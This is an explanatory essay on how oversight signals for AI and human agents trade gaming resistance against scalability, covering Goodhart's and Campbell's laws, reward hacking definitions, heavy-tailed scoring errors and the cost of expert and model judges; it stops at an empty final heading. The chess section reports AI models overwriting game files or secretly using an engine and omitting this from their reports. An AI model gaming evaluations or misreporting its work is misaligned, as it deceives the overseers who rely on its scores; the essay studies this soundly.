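# The trade-off between gaming resistance and scalability in oversight signals

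## What oversight signals are and why they get gamed

An oversight signal is any score, rating or measured result used to judge an agent and steer what it does next. Exam marks, crime figures, customer ratings and the scores developers use to train AI systems are all oversight signals. An AI coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes a request such as "fix this bug" and writes the code change itself. It is a convenient example because its owner can judge it in three quite different ways.

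The owner can run automatic tests, which are short programs that run the new code on known inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. A test run usually takes minutes and costs almost nothing, so the owner can test every change. The owner can also ask an experienced engineer to read the change. This takes up part of the engineer's day, but the engineer may notice problems that no test covers. Or the owner can wait six months and see whether users still rely on the code.

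Tests often miss unusual cases, as *TritonRL* (2025) notes, so code can pass them without doing the job. An expert reviewer is harder to fool, though a tired one may still approve a faulty change if it is tidy and confidently described. Good results over six months of real use are even harder to fake, but by the time they are in, the owner may have switched to a newer agent.

The slow answer also needs interpreting. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 accepted changes in 215 open-source projects for at least five months, and recorded when someone first altered or deleted each line. Developers did not alter the agents' code any sooner than code by humans. They altered it later when every accepted change counted equally, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when every line counted equally, which let a few huge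 changes dominate. In an invented example from the paper, a project accepts 100 changes. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The short-lived share is 91% if counted by line but 1% if counted by change.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, varied nine such choices. When the analysis treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 versions of the comparison across projects showed developers altering code from Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, sooner than human code. That fell to 3 of 22 when the analysis allowed for lines in one project changing together. Developers also edit code to extend it, so an altered line isn't necessarily bad, and survival, like a test result, is only a proxy for good software.

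The *target* is what the owner actually wants, which is software that works and that people can maintain. From here on, *agent* means the person, organisation or AI system being judged. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly selection, pay or training pushes the signal up. An owner who glances at test results once a month applies very little, while a developer who adjusts the agent after each of a million test runs applies a great deal. At that level of pressure, gaming, in which the signal rises without a matching rise in the target, becomes a serious worry.

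### Measuring things that respond

Most everyday measurement involves no such pressure. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about how to evaluate government programmes, uses the example of an optical illusion in which the longer of two lines looks shorter until someone lays a ruler beside them. He notes that a person who trusts the ruler assumes that the lines keep their length during the measurement, that the ruler is rigid, and that the heat and moisture of the hand don't happen to stretch it near one line and shrink it near the other.

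Nobody worries about that last possibility, because a line has nothing to gain from a high reading, so it would take a very unlikely coincidence. But when a police department's budget depends on its crime figures, errors in the department's favour need no coincidence. Ordinary measurement error pushes some readings up and others down, whereas errors that come from a response to the score tend to push the same way, so collecting more readings does not cancel them.

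A signal can be gamed without anyone intending it. Suppose a company runs a set of tests on code that its engineers wrote before the tests existed. The pass rate is a fair guide to the quality of the code, because the code wasn't shaped to fit those tests. Now suppose the company trains an agent to pass them. Training strengthens whatever habits led to passes, including both good programming and quirks that happen to suit the tests. A pass is then weaker evidence of good code, even though the tests haven't changed.

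### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities gave up direct limits on bank lending and set out to control credit mainly through interest rates. Economists at the Bank of England had estimated equations for the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms choose to hold. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, quotes an earlier Bank study that judged such equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". In 1972 they proved "spectacularly wrong", according to *Financial deregulation in the early 1970s*, a historical account of the episode.

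*Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry by Charles Goodhart, describes a pattern that extended beyond Britain. In the early 1970s, when Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England, central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

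Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Luck could also explain part of the pattern. Central banks chose the measure with the best record, and the best record in any group usually owes something to luck, which does not last. *Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) describes the same problem in road safety. Connecticut cracked down on speeding after a record year for traffic deaths. Deaths then fell from 324 to 284, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving all 40 lives, although a record year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even without any intervention. The end of a lucky run could bring a chosen money measure back to the level of the others, but it would not normally push it below them.

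Other parts of the British system show more plainly how banks responded to controls. Banks had to hold a set share of their assets in liquid form, so that they could quickly turn them into cash. Goodhart's later memoir, *Competition and Credit Control* (2014), explains that the banks could "manufacture" such assets. By shifting their relative interest rates, they could lead customers to borrow through commercial bills, which counted as liquid, instead of through ordinary loans, which did not. The ratio would look healthier, but the authorities would have no more control over credit than before.

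Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is a number that someone has to hit, whereas an overseer's target, in the sense used above, is the thing the number stands for.) Goodhart was describing a relationship between two quantities, money and national income, which fails when a government tries to use it for control. Strathern's version drops the relationship and covers any measure at all. It also turns a tendency into a flat rule, since Goodhart said only that the regularity "will tend to" collapse. This difference matters to anyone choosing between signals, because if every measure fails as soon as it becomes a target, there is no point in asking which one fails more slowly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) remarks that people have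 applied the law so widely that its meaning has perhaps become ambiguous, and adds that Campbell arguably formulated it first.

Campbell wrote about social indicators, the statistics governments use to track crime, schooling or employment. As early as 1969, he warned that governments would come to treat the indicators as the goal, in place of the problems behind them. In one of his examples, a new chief, Orlando Wilson, reorganised the Chicago police, and recorded petty thefts rose sharply. Wilson had predicted this because he was also reforming the record-keeping, and many complaints had previously gone unrecorded. The murder figures hardly moved. "Not all measures are equally susceptible," Campbell observed. A police officer can leave a petty theft out of the records much more easily than a murder.

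The full law followed in the 1976 paper and has two parts. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. The clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police solve, illustrates both. Drawing on the work of the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell reports that departments under pressure to raise the rate left complaints unrecorded, or put off recording them until they had solved the crime, which made the rate misleading. Worse, the pressure distorted justice itself, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which Skolnick believed he had never committed.

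Campbell compared votes and census returns in Chicago. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more, and he thought they were right to. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had worked for years to corrupt them, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently. A signal with few safeguards can therefore be more reliable than a heavily guarded one if nobody has a reason to manipulate it. Campbell admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal, and he names exceptions such as the American cost-of-living index, which seemed fairly resistant to distortion even though governments used it.

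Goodhart adds that authorities who have announced a target like to show that they have met it, so when they notice someone manipulating the figures, they may decide to ignore it.

### How developers train language models on signals

The pressure on an AI system is more direct than any a central bank or police chief can apply, because developers use the signal to change the system itself. A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of internal numbers called parameters. Developers first set these by having the model predict the next word across a very large body of text. They then adjust them by scoring the model's own answers, and the scores usually come from one of two sources.

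One oversight signal is human opinion. People read answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. Developers use these preferences to train a second AI model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer to a request a single score, higher when people would probably like the answer better. The language model then writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the notation of *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), the aim is to maximise the average of *r*(*x*, *y*), where *r* is the reward model's score for answer *y* to request *x*. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People don't have to read every answer, because a reward model trained on a limited number of their judgements can score as many answers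 as developers want. However, the reward model only predicts human preference, which is itself a stand-in for the quality of the answer.

The other source is a program that checks the answer. For many tasks, it is hard to show a model how to reach the right answer but easy to check whether it has done so. *What Broke & Why* (2026) sums up the approach as "check the destination, skip the path". In the training cycle described in *ReSyn* (2026), the model makes several attempts at each question. A checker gives each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and an update to the parameters makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. The checker might compare a mathematical answer with the known result, run tests on a piece of code, or look up a fact in a database. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to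 Agentic AI* (2026) says the method's main advantage is that it has no reward model to make mistakes. The remaining way to fail is for a wrong answer to pass the check. The guide's formula also includes a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from an earlier version of itself, which in effect limits the optimisation pressure.

### The question

The coding example suggests that signals get scarcer or slower as they get harder to game. Tests are plentiful and fairly easy to satisfy without doing good work, expert reviews are fewer and harder to fool, and six months of use is the slowest signal and the hardest to fake. If this pattern holds generally, anyone who oversees a capable agent must choose between many judgements that may stop meaning much and a few that arrive too late to guide the agent. But three signals from one field don't establish the pattern. In Chicago, the murder count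 was no more expensive to collect than the count of petty thefts, yet it resisted gaming far better.

For a given target and amount of optimisation pressure, does a signal that keeps tracking the target more faithfully have to yield fewer useful judgements for the same money, time and skilled labour? Where it does, how should an overseer combine the plentiful signal with the scarce one?

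## What it means for a signal to resist gaming

The Chicago police could falsify both the petty-theft and the murder figures, but the petty-theft figures were far easier to shrink. Gaming resistance is therefore a matter of degree, and a definition that ignores this excludes almost every signal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a signal "unhackable" if no change in the agent's behaviour can raise it while lowering the target. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. If the owner scores only the attic, the robot can gain a point by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms, which leaves the house dirtier. Scoring both the attic and the bedroom seems to solve the problem, because a result with fewer clean rooms then never scores higher than one with more.

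But suppose the robot can clean some rooms on only some days. If it cleans the attic and the kitchen every day, it earns 1 point a day and the owner gets two clean rooms. It earns more, 1.1 points a day, by cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten, but the owner then gets an average of only 1.1 clean rooms a day. Skalse and colleagues prove that once an agent can mix its behaviour like this, a signal is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the target does, or if either the signal or the target gives all behaviour the same value. Nearly every useful signal fails this standard, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

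### Gaming resistance as a curve

A useful way to show gaming resistance is to plot how much of the target the overseer gets on average against optimisation pressure. A signal resists gaming to the extent that its curve keeps rising as the pressure grows.

The simplest way to apply a known amount of pressure is to have a model write *n* answers to the same request and keep the one with the highest score. In a 2022 post on measuring Goodhart's law, OpenAI measures this pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much the chosen answers, as a group, differ from the model's ordinary ones. For the best of *n* answers, it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Choosing the best of 100 answers gives about 3.6 units, and reaching 10 units takes about 60,000 answers, because each further unit requires nearly three times as many. The values on the vertical axis are harder to obtain, because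 someone has to measure the target itself, or something much closer to it than the signal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible outcomes into four kinds. In the mildest, the target rises to its maximum and the signal stays informative even among top scorers. In the "benign" case, the target still rises, but the signal becomes less and less informative about which top scorers are better. In the "weak" case, the target levels off below its maximum, and in the "strong" case, it falls to its minimum. The ranking of two signals can also reverse as pressure increases. A signal that works well for choosing among ten candidates may be the worse choice among a million, so any claim that one signal resists gaming better than another needs to specify the level of pressure.

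Gaming resistance is easy to confuse with validity, which is a signal's agreement with its target under ordinary conditions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The target was shorter commutes and the signal was average speed. As long as the self-driving cars drove much as people do, higher average speed went with shorter commutes. After training raised average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes were longer than before.

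Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. The signal must correlate with the target under some baseline behaviour, and optimising the signal must leave the target below its baseline level. The first condition rules out signals that never tracked the target. But the definition excludes cases where the target rises and then falls halfway back to the baseline, which an overseer would also want to know about.

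Gaming resistance is also different from low noise. An automatic test that always returns the same verdict on the same code has no noise, yet an agent can learn to pass it with code that works only on the tested inputs. A panel of engineers may be hard to fool even if its members often disagree, which makes their verdicts noisy.

Secrecy instead reduces the pressure on a signal. Employees can't easily game a bonus if they don't know how their boss calculates it, but the protection ends when they find out. A model can also learn a secret scoring rule by trial and error during training, since every score reveals a little about it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows in an economic model that merely giving more people access to a signal can make it less informative for those who already used it. For example, if employers start to look at a school test, pupils have more reason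 to inflate their results, and the school learns less from the test.

### Four ways for signal and target to part

When a company tries out many agents and keeps the top scorer, the winner is probably both good and lucky. This can happen even if the agents don't know that a test exists and the company is honest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional type of Goodhart effect and consider it the most fundamental, because it affects every inexact measure.

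In the other routes, somebody changes what they do. People can shift effort towards whatever the score counts, as when a teacher whose pay depends on maths results cuts back on history. The work is real but partly misdirected. An agent can also change the score directly, for instance by editing the file that holds the tests. Skalse and colleagues note that researchers often separate this "tampering" from other reward hacking, but consider the distinction imprecise because a sufficiently complete scoring rule could also penalise tampering. Finally, someone can choose which cases are measured, as police departments did to raise their clearance rates, or as a surgeon might by turning away the sickest patients.

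Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by cause, so their types don't match these routes one to one. Setting a score without affecting anything else is "metric manipulation", which they treat as causal when the overseer does it and adversarial when an agent does. Most shifting of effort is adversarial in their scheme. So is choosing the cases, which resembles their model of an agent who selects first, knowing how the overseer will select later. Their extremal type can accompany any of the four routes. It arises when pressure pushes the signal into a range where nobody has checked it, much as a wind gauge may read too low in a gale stronger than it was built for.

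*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional type doesn't feel like what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first objection is fair as a point about the law's origins, but an overseer who ends up with a worse agent has lost something whether or not anyone intended it. The second is a good reason to distinguish the ways a signal can fail, because they call for different defences. Locking the test files stops an agent from editing them, but it doesn't stop a teacher from neglecting history lessons.

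### The best of a hundred

A small calculation shows how much luck alone can distort test results. Suppose a company tests 100 candidate agents whose target values follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test adds an independent error with the same distribution, so the signal is the sum of the two and has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

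The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the top signal averages 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Because target and error vary equally, each accounts for half of a score on average, and the winner's target value is only about 1.8. If the company could see the target directly, it would pick a candidate worth about 2.5. Choosing by the signal instead loses nearly a third of the possible gain, and anyone who takes the winning score at face value will think the agent is about twice as good as it is.

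If the company tests every candidate four times and averages the results, the winner's target value rises to about 2.2, at four times the cost. This works only if the errors are independent across tests. If all four tests share the same distortion, the winner's target value stays at 1.8 despite the extra cost.

More selection also helps. Among 10,000 candidates, the top scorer has an average target value of 2.7, against 3.9 for the best candidate. This is Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, in which the target keeps rising even though the correlation between signal and target shrinks towards zero among the very highest scores. Whenever target and error are jointly normal and the signal correlates positively with the target before selection, selecting harder never lowers the average target value.

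### When rare errors are enormous

Suppose the testing software in the example also has a bug that gives 20 extra points to one candidate in 1,000, whatever its quality. Among 100 candidates, there is a 90% chance that none gets the extra points, and the bug lowers the winner's average target value only from 1.8 to 1.6. Among 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets them, and that candidate will almost certainly win. The average winning score rises from about 5 to about 15, while the average target value falls to 1.0. With 3,000 candidates, the average target value falls to 0.6.

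With even more candidates, the target recovers, because several of them now have the bug and the choice between them depends on ordinary quality. But if there is always a rarer and larger error to find, the target may never recover. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because one is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

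Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of selecting on a signal depends on how heavy the tail of its error is. Suppose candidates pass only if their signal *V* + *X* exceeds a threshold *t*, where *V* is the target value and *X* is an independent error. If *X* has a heavy enough tail compared with *V*, the average target value of the candidates who pass falls back to the population average as *t* grows. If the tail of *X* is light enough and *V* has no upper limit, their average target value rises without limit.

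Selection that lets the target fall back to its average is useless but not harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the difference between useless and harmful selection to separate weak from strong forms of the law. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harmful case by making large errors more likely when the target value is low. Selecting for the signal then drives the target towards zero, the lowest value it can take.

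Light-tailed errors are no guarantee either if the size of the error depends on the target. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, candidates within one standard deviation of the average get noisy scores, and everyone else gets an exact one. The scores are right on average at every target value. Yet as selection becomes more extreme, nearly all the winners are middling candidates with lucky scores, so the limit of their average target value can't be more than one standard deviation above the overall average.

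Heavy tails also weaken the training penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, a drift that developers often measure by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the error in the score is heavy-tailed, a model can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce an answer with an enormous score. This can make its average score arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero and its answers get no better. Capping the score prevents this but can create a new distortion where extreme results matter, as they do for an agent that trades stocks.

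To see whether real errors look like this, Kwa and colleagues had a reward model score 16,000 passages written by a language model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. The researchers also searched directly for passages with extreme scores and found only modest gains, though the search covered a tiny part of what a model could write. In other experiments, optimising hard against reward models eventually made answers worse, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the quality the reward model is meant to measure, so that whatever earns an undeserved high score may also tend to make an answer bad.

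### A definition from information theory

Drawing such a curve requires some measurement of the target. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) look for a kind of gaming resistance that doesn't require this measurement. Suppose two AI agents each read the same document and report on it, and the overseer can't judge whether the reports are right. The overseer scores the reports by their mutual information, which measures how much one report reveals about the other and is zero when the two are statistically independent.

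Let *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ be what the two agents took from the document, and let θ(*Y*₁) be the first agent's report after any rewriting. The data processing inequality gives *I*(θ(*Y*₁); *Y*₂) ≤ *I*(*Y*₁; *Y*₂). Rewriting can lose facts about the document but can't create any. Robertson and Koyejo call a score gaming-resistant if no such rewriting can raise its expected value. In practice, they ask a language model whether two reports seem to come from the same source. The score is the share of true pairs it recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1.

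The change of question mattered. When asked to compare quality, a model with access to the original news article scored summaries containing an invented conspiracy theory 0.70 on average and human-written summaries 0.23. Robertson and Koyejo also tried four attacks on summaries of Reddit posts, such as alternating capitals or inserting markers. The same-source method still ranked a pair of faithful reports above a pair with one bad report at least 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The quality judge fell as low as 54%.

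As a general definition, though, it leaves a lot out. A score that gives everyone zero would satisfy the definition, since no rewriting can raise it, but its curve would be flat. The definition also covers only expected scores, so it doesn't rule out generating thousands of reports and keeping whichever scores highest by chance.

The guarantee also does not cover an agent that adds useless overlap, so low scores for distorted reports, though valuable, defend against only one kind of gaming. Two reviewers who both copy out a paper's reference list will agree closely without having assessed the paper, and two who make the same mistake will agree about that too. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge both problems. The guarantee also applies to the true mutual information, but the overseer sees only a model's estimate, and the estimates rose slightly under all four attacks.

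### Exam technique

Learning exam technique is harder to classify because it takes honest effort and breaks no rules. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) argues that whether effort to raise a score counts as gaming or self-improvement depends on which kinds of effort the evaluator values. Practice at eliminating wrong options in multiple-choice questions is gaming if a university wants to know how much chemistry applicants understand, but it may be part of what the university wants to measure if it is looking for students who will cope with its exams.

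Even after the target is named, telling gaming from improvement can require knowing what the effort causes. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) discusses whether rewarding punctuality makes employees more productive. Productive people may tend to be punctual even if becoming punctual doesn't make anyone more productive.

Frankel and Kartik's model shows when gaming makes a test score less informative. Each person has a natural level η, the score they would get without trying to impress anyone, and a gaming ability γ, which covers skill at manipulation and willingness to cheat. In the version in *Improving Information*, the burden of raising the score to *x* is (*x* − η)²/γ. If the stakes are *s*, and observers raise their estimate of a person by β for each extra point, the person's best choice is *x* = η + *s*βγ/2. When everyone has the same γ, all scores rise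 by the same amount, so gaming wastes effort but preserves the ranking and the information in the scores. When γ differs between people, higher stakes make the score reveal more about γ and less about η.

Even then, the score may remain useful if γ is related to something the overseer wants. *Stakes and Signals* examines a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same test either for school accountability or for admission to top universities. The score gap between richer and poorer students was wider when admission was at stake, which fits the idea that richer students had prepared more. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted students' results at university, so preparation made the test more informative for that purpose.

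### Chess with an engine

Chess has become a standard setting for testing whether AI models cheat. Fortune (2025) reported that Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told several models to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Some of the models ran Stockfish to choose their own moves or overwrote the game's files.

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a later version of this test in November 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra was told that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess", and only a win earned a point. It used an engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition, which described working things out through one's own knowledge and reasoning but did not forbid engines. Astra then played five games without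 an engine and lost them all.

With only five games, an agent that used the engine 40% of the time would still play all of them clean about once in 13 attempts. But the change from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be luck. Hoang also tried 41 versions of the instructions three times each and ran ten fresh games with the five most promising, which guards against choosing a wording that was only lucky. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning", with no linked definition, cut engine use to one game in ten.

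Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one, and that the original test couldn't distinguish the two. That is right about the model's honesty, but whether the score was gamed depends on what the tester wanted to measure. Astra's 19 wins with an engine were almost worthless as evidence of how well it plays chess, whatever it understood by "ability". If the tester instead wanted to know whether Astra could beat a strong program with the tools available, the wins were genuine and there was no gaming.

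The effect of the clearer wording suggests that much of the behaviour came from ambiguity, although the silence about the engine is harder to excuse that way. The scoring also left little room for honest play, because a model that couldn't beat the opponent unaided got zero however well it played and could score only by using the engine.

In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objects that Hoang could try different wordings and see which worked, whereas someone with a practical task needs to know beforehand that the model will do what they mean. An overseer can't foresee every misreading, but doesn't have to rely on the result alone. The number of wins didn't show whether Astra or the engine had chosen the moves, but a record of the commands Astra ran showed this immediately.

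## What it means for a signal to scale

Scalability is the number of useful judgements a signal yields for a given amount of money, time and skilled labour. For example, a person can read the commands behind 20 games of chess, but not those behind a million training runs. Scalability depends on five things. *Cost* is the price of one judgement. *Delay* is the time between the agent's action and its score. *Density* is higher when fewer of the agent's decisions share a score, so scoring every line of code is denser than giving a month's project one score. *Noise* is the random error in each judgement, and *supply* is the number of qualified judges the overseer can find.

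### The price of a five-point difference

Suppose a company wants to know which of two coding models is better, and their true pass rates are 52.5% and 47.5%. Luck affects each result, so the company needs enough results to tell the models apart. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference between two equally good models, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one. If each judgement is a pass or a fail on a separate task, the number needed per model is

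*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the pass rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that match the two risks. Near 50%, the square brackets come to about 0.5, so *n* is about 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or 1,570. The two models together need 3,140 judgements. At 10 cents each, the comparison costs about $314. At $60 for an expert review, it costs about $188,000.

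Sixty dollars is a reasonable price. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations judge AI models' work on tasks from their own fields. A review took 109 minutes on average, which costs $86 at median wages. At $86 per review, the comparison would cost about $270,000 and take 5,700 hours.

Halving a difference quadruples the number of judgements needed to detect it. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Those three ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so a question-by-question comparison might still separate some of those models.

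*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such comparisons because they cancel out the difficulty that both models face. If difficulty is spread evenly and the two models' chances of success on each question correlate at 0.5, Miller's formula reduces the number of judgements per model from 1,570 to about 1,310. Having each model answer every question ten times reduces the number of questions to about 370 but raises the number of judgements to about 3,700 per model. This works well when questions are scarce and a program does the marking, but very badly when an expert has to read every answer.

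Many judgements can also contain less information than they seem to. One reading test has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the margin of error, so the test is about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions.

### Cost multiplied by variance

If a judgement costs *c* and its variance is σ², a budget *B* buys *B*/*c* judgements, and their average has a variance of *c*σ²/*B*. For a fixed budget, precision therefore depends on cost multiplied by variance. Researchers who run computer simulations face the same choice between many rough runs and a few precise ones. *Adaptive importance sampling via minimization of estimators of cross-entropy* (2015) explains that some of them call this product the "inefficiency constant".

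Suppose engineers score code changes from 0 to 100. A quick look costs $2 and has a random error with a standard deviation of 30 points, while a careful review costs $20 and reduces that standard deviation to 8 points. Measuring the quality of a single change with a standard error of 2 points takes 225 quick looks, for $450, or 16 careful reviews, for $320. The careful reviews cost less in total, even though each one costs ten times as much as a quick look.

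The answer changes if the owner wants to know the agent's average quality over many changes. Suppose the true quality of the changes has a standard deviation of 20 points, and each engineer scores a different change. The owner now needs 325 quick looks, for $650, or 116 careful reviews, for $2,320. Careful reading removes the reviewer's error, but only a larger sample reduces the effect of variation between changes. Where outcomes vary enormously, as purchases do in advertising experiments, the total can be expensive even if each measurement is very cheap.

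The product covers only noise, not a consistent bias such as a preference for tidy code.

### Delay and density

Suppose the owner's only signal is whether users still rely on the code after six months. If each correction to the agent depends on the previous result, the owner can make only two rounds of corrections a year. Starting a new trial every week would eventually produce weekly results, but each would describe the agent as it was six months earlier.

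In online debates about AI alignment, some people argue that selection on long-run results is a weak force because it is so slow. They think people improve things mostly by thinking about the design and by trial and error over days or weeks, and much less by trying something for a year and keeping what worked. A rough calculation supports them. Picking the best of ten agents twice a year conveys at most 2 × log₂10 ≈ 6.6 bits about what the owner wants, whereas a million pass-or-fail tests can convey up to a million bits.

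Others reply that developers try several training methods and keep the ones whose results look best, so slow results can still shape everything an agent learns from fast signals. That seems right for coarse choices, since a few bits of information a year are enough to reject a bad training method, though too few to train an agent to program.

Low density causes a similar shortage of information. Software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more turns on a task and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words), according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026). They often get only one score at the end. A Dwarkesh Podcast post on learning efficiency points out that a model learning to predict text gets a signal on every token. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, and if only 1% of attempts pass, the average falls to 0.08 bits. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*,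 from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that a 2025 version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 23,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition to get one pass-or-fail result.

A single result for a task with thousands of steps does not show which steps mattered. Suppose an agent sometimes rereads the specification before it edits a file, and this habit raises its pass rate by 5 percentage points. Detecting that from final results takes about 1,570 runs with the habit and 1,570 without it. The same runs can test other habits if the habits vary independently, but detecting one that raises the pass rate by only half a point takes 100 times as many runs.

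Scoring each step separately gives more detail, but the scores are noisier because a step's value depends on the situation the agent was in. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes the two kinds of score, giving more weight to step scores where the model was less sure of what it wrote. In two simulated environments, this produced higher average success rates than the comparison methods.

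### The supply of judges

Patwardhan and colleagues required their experts to have at least four years' experience in the occupation and to complete an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The experts had 14 years' experience on average, and an overseer can't quickly increase the number of such people by paying more. If a company finds only 20 qualified reviewers who can each spare ten hours a week, the 5,700 hours of review in the earlier example will take more than six months.

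Even less specialised work can run short of people. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited online workers to check facts in AI-written sentences. They asked for 256 hours of work in each of ten experiments and received an average of 185.

### Model judges with a rubric

A rubric breaks a vague question, such as whether a legal answer is good, into a list of specific criteria. This makes human judgement cheaper and easier to automate. In *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts scored answers against rubrics for about $1.50 an answer. At that price, comparing two models would cost about $4,700, although someone has to write the rubrics first.

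Language models can apply the same criteria for less money. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning, two of the three models tested agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In *MKA* (2026), an automatic grader gave the same verdict as experts on 96.2% of criteria, while experts agreed with each other on 99.8%, so the grader disagreed with an expert about 19 times as often as another expert did.

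Wording the criteria as yes-or-no questions, with no partial credit, raised agreement by about 20 points in *ResearchRubrics* (2025). Part of that gain may be chance agreement, which is more likely when judges have only two options.

The company can afford to offset a grader's random mistakes with more judgements. If the grader gives the wrong verdict one time in five, equally often for both models, the 5-point difference shrinks to 3 points and the company needs about 4,360 judgements per model. At 10 cents each, the judgements for both models cost $872. But suppose the grader's only error is passing one in ten of the weaker model's failures. The weaker model's score then rises from 47.5% to 52.75%, just above the better model's 52.5%, and a larger sample would not correct this. A few expert judgements could reveal the error.

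Model graders sometimes make large systematic errors. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared model graders with teaching assistants on 56 student projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol marked projects an average of 48.1 points out of 100 lower than the assistants did. Its average absolute error was also 48.1 points, so it marked few, if any, projects higher than they did. A penalty that is the same for every project doesn't affect how the projects compare. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 marked 41.2 points lower than the assistants, but its marks had the highest correlation with theirs, at 0.74.

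Panels of model judges help little when the members make the same mistakes. If the errors of *K* judges each have variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (σ²/*K*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]. With a correlation of 0.8, three judges triple the cost and remove only 13% of the variance. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a cheap judge was confident and wrong, and found that the median verdict of three language models was wrong in the same way in all of them.

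### Critics and debates

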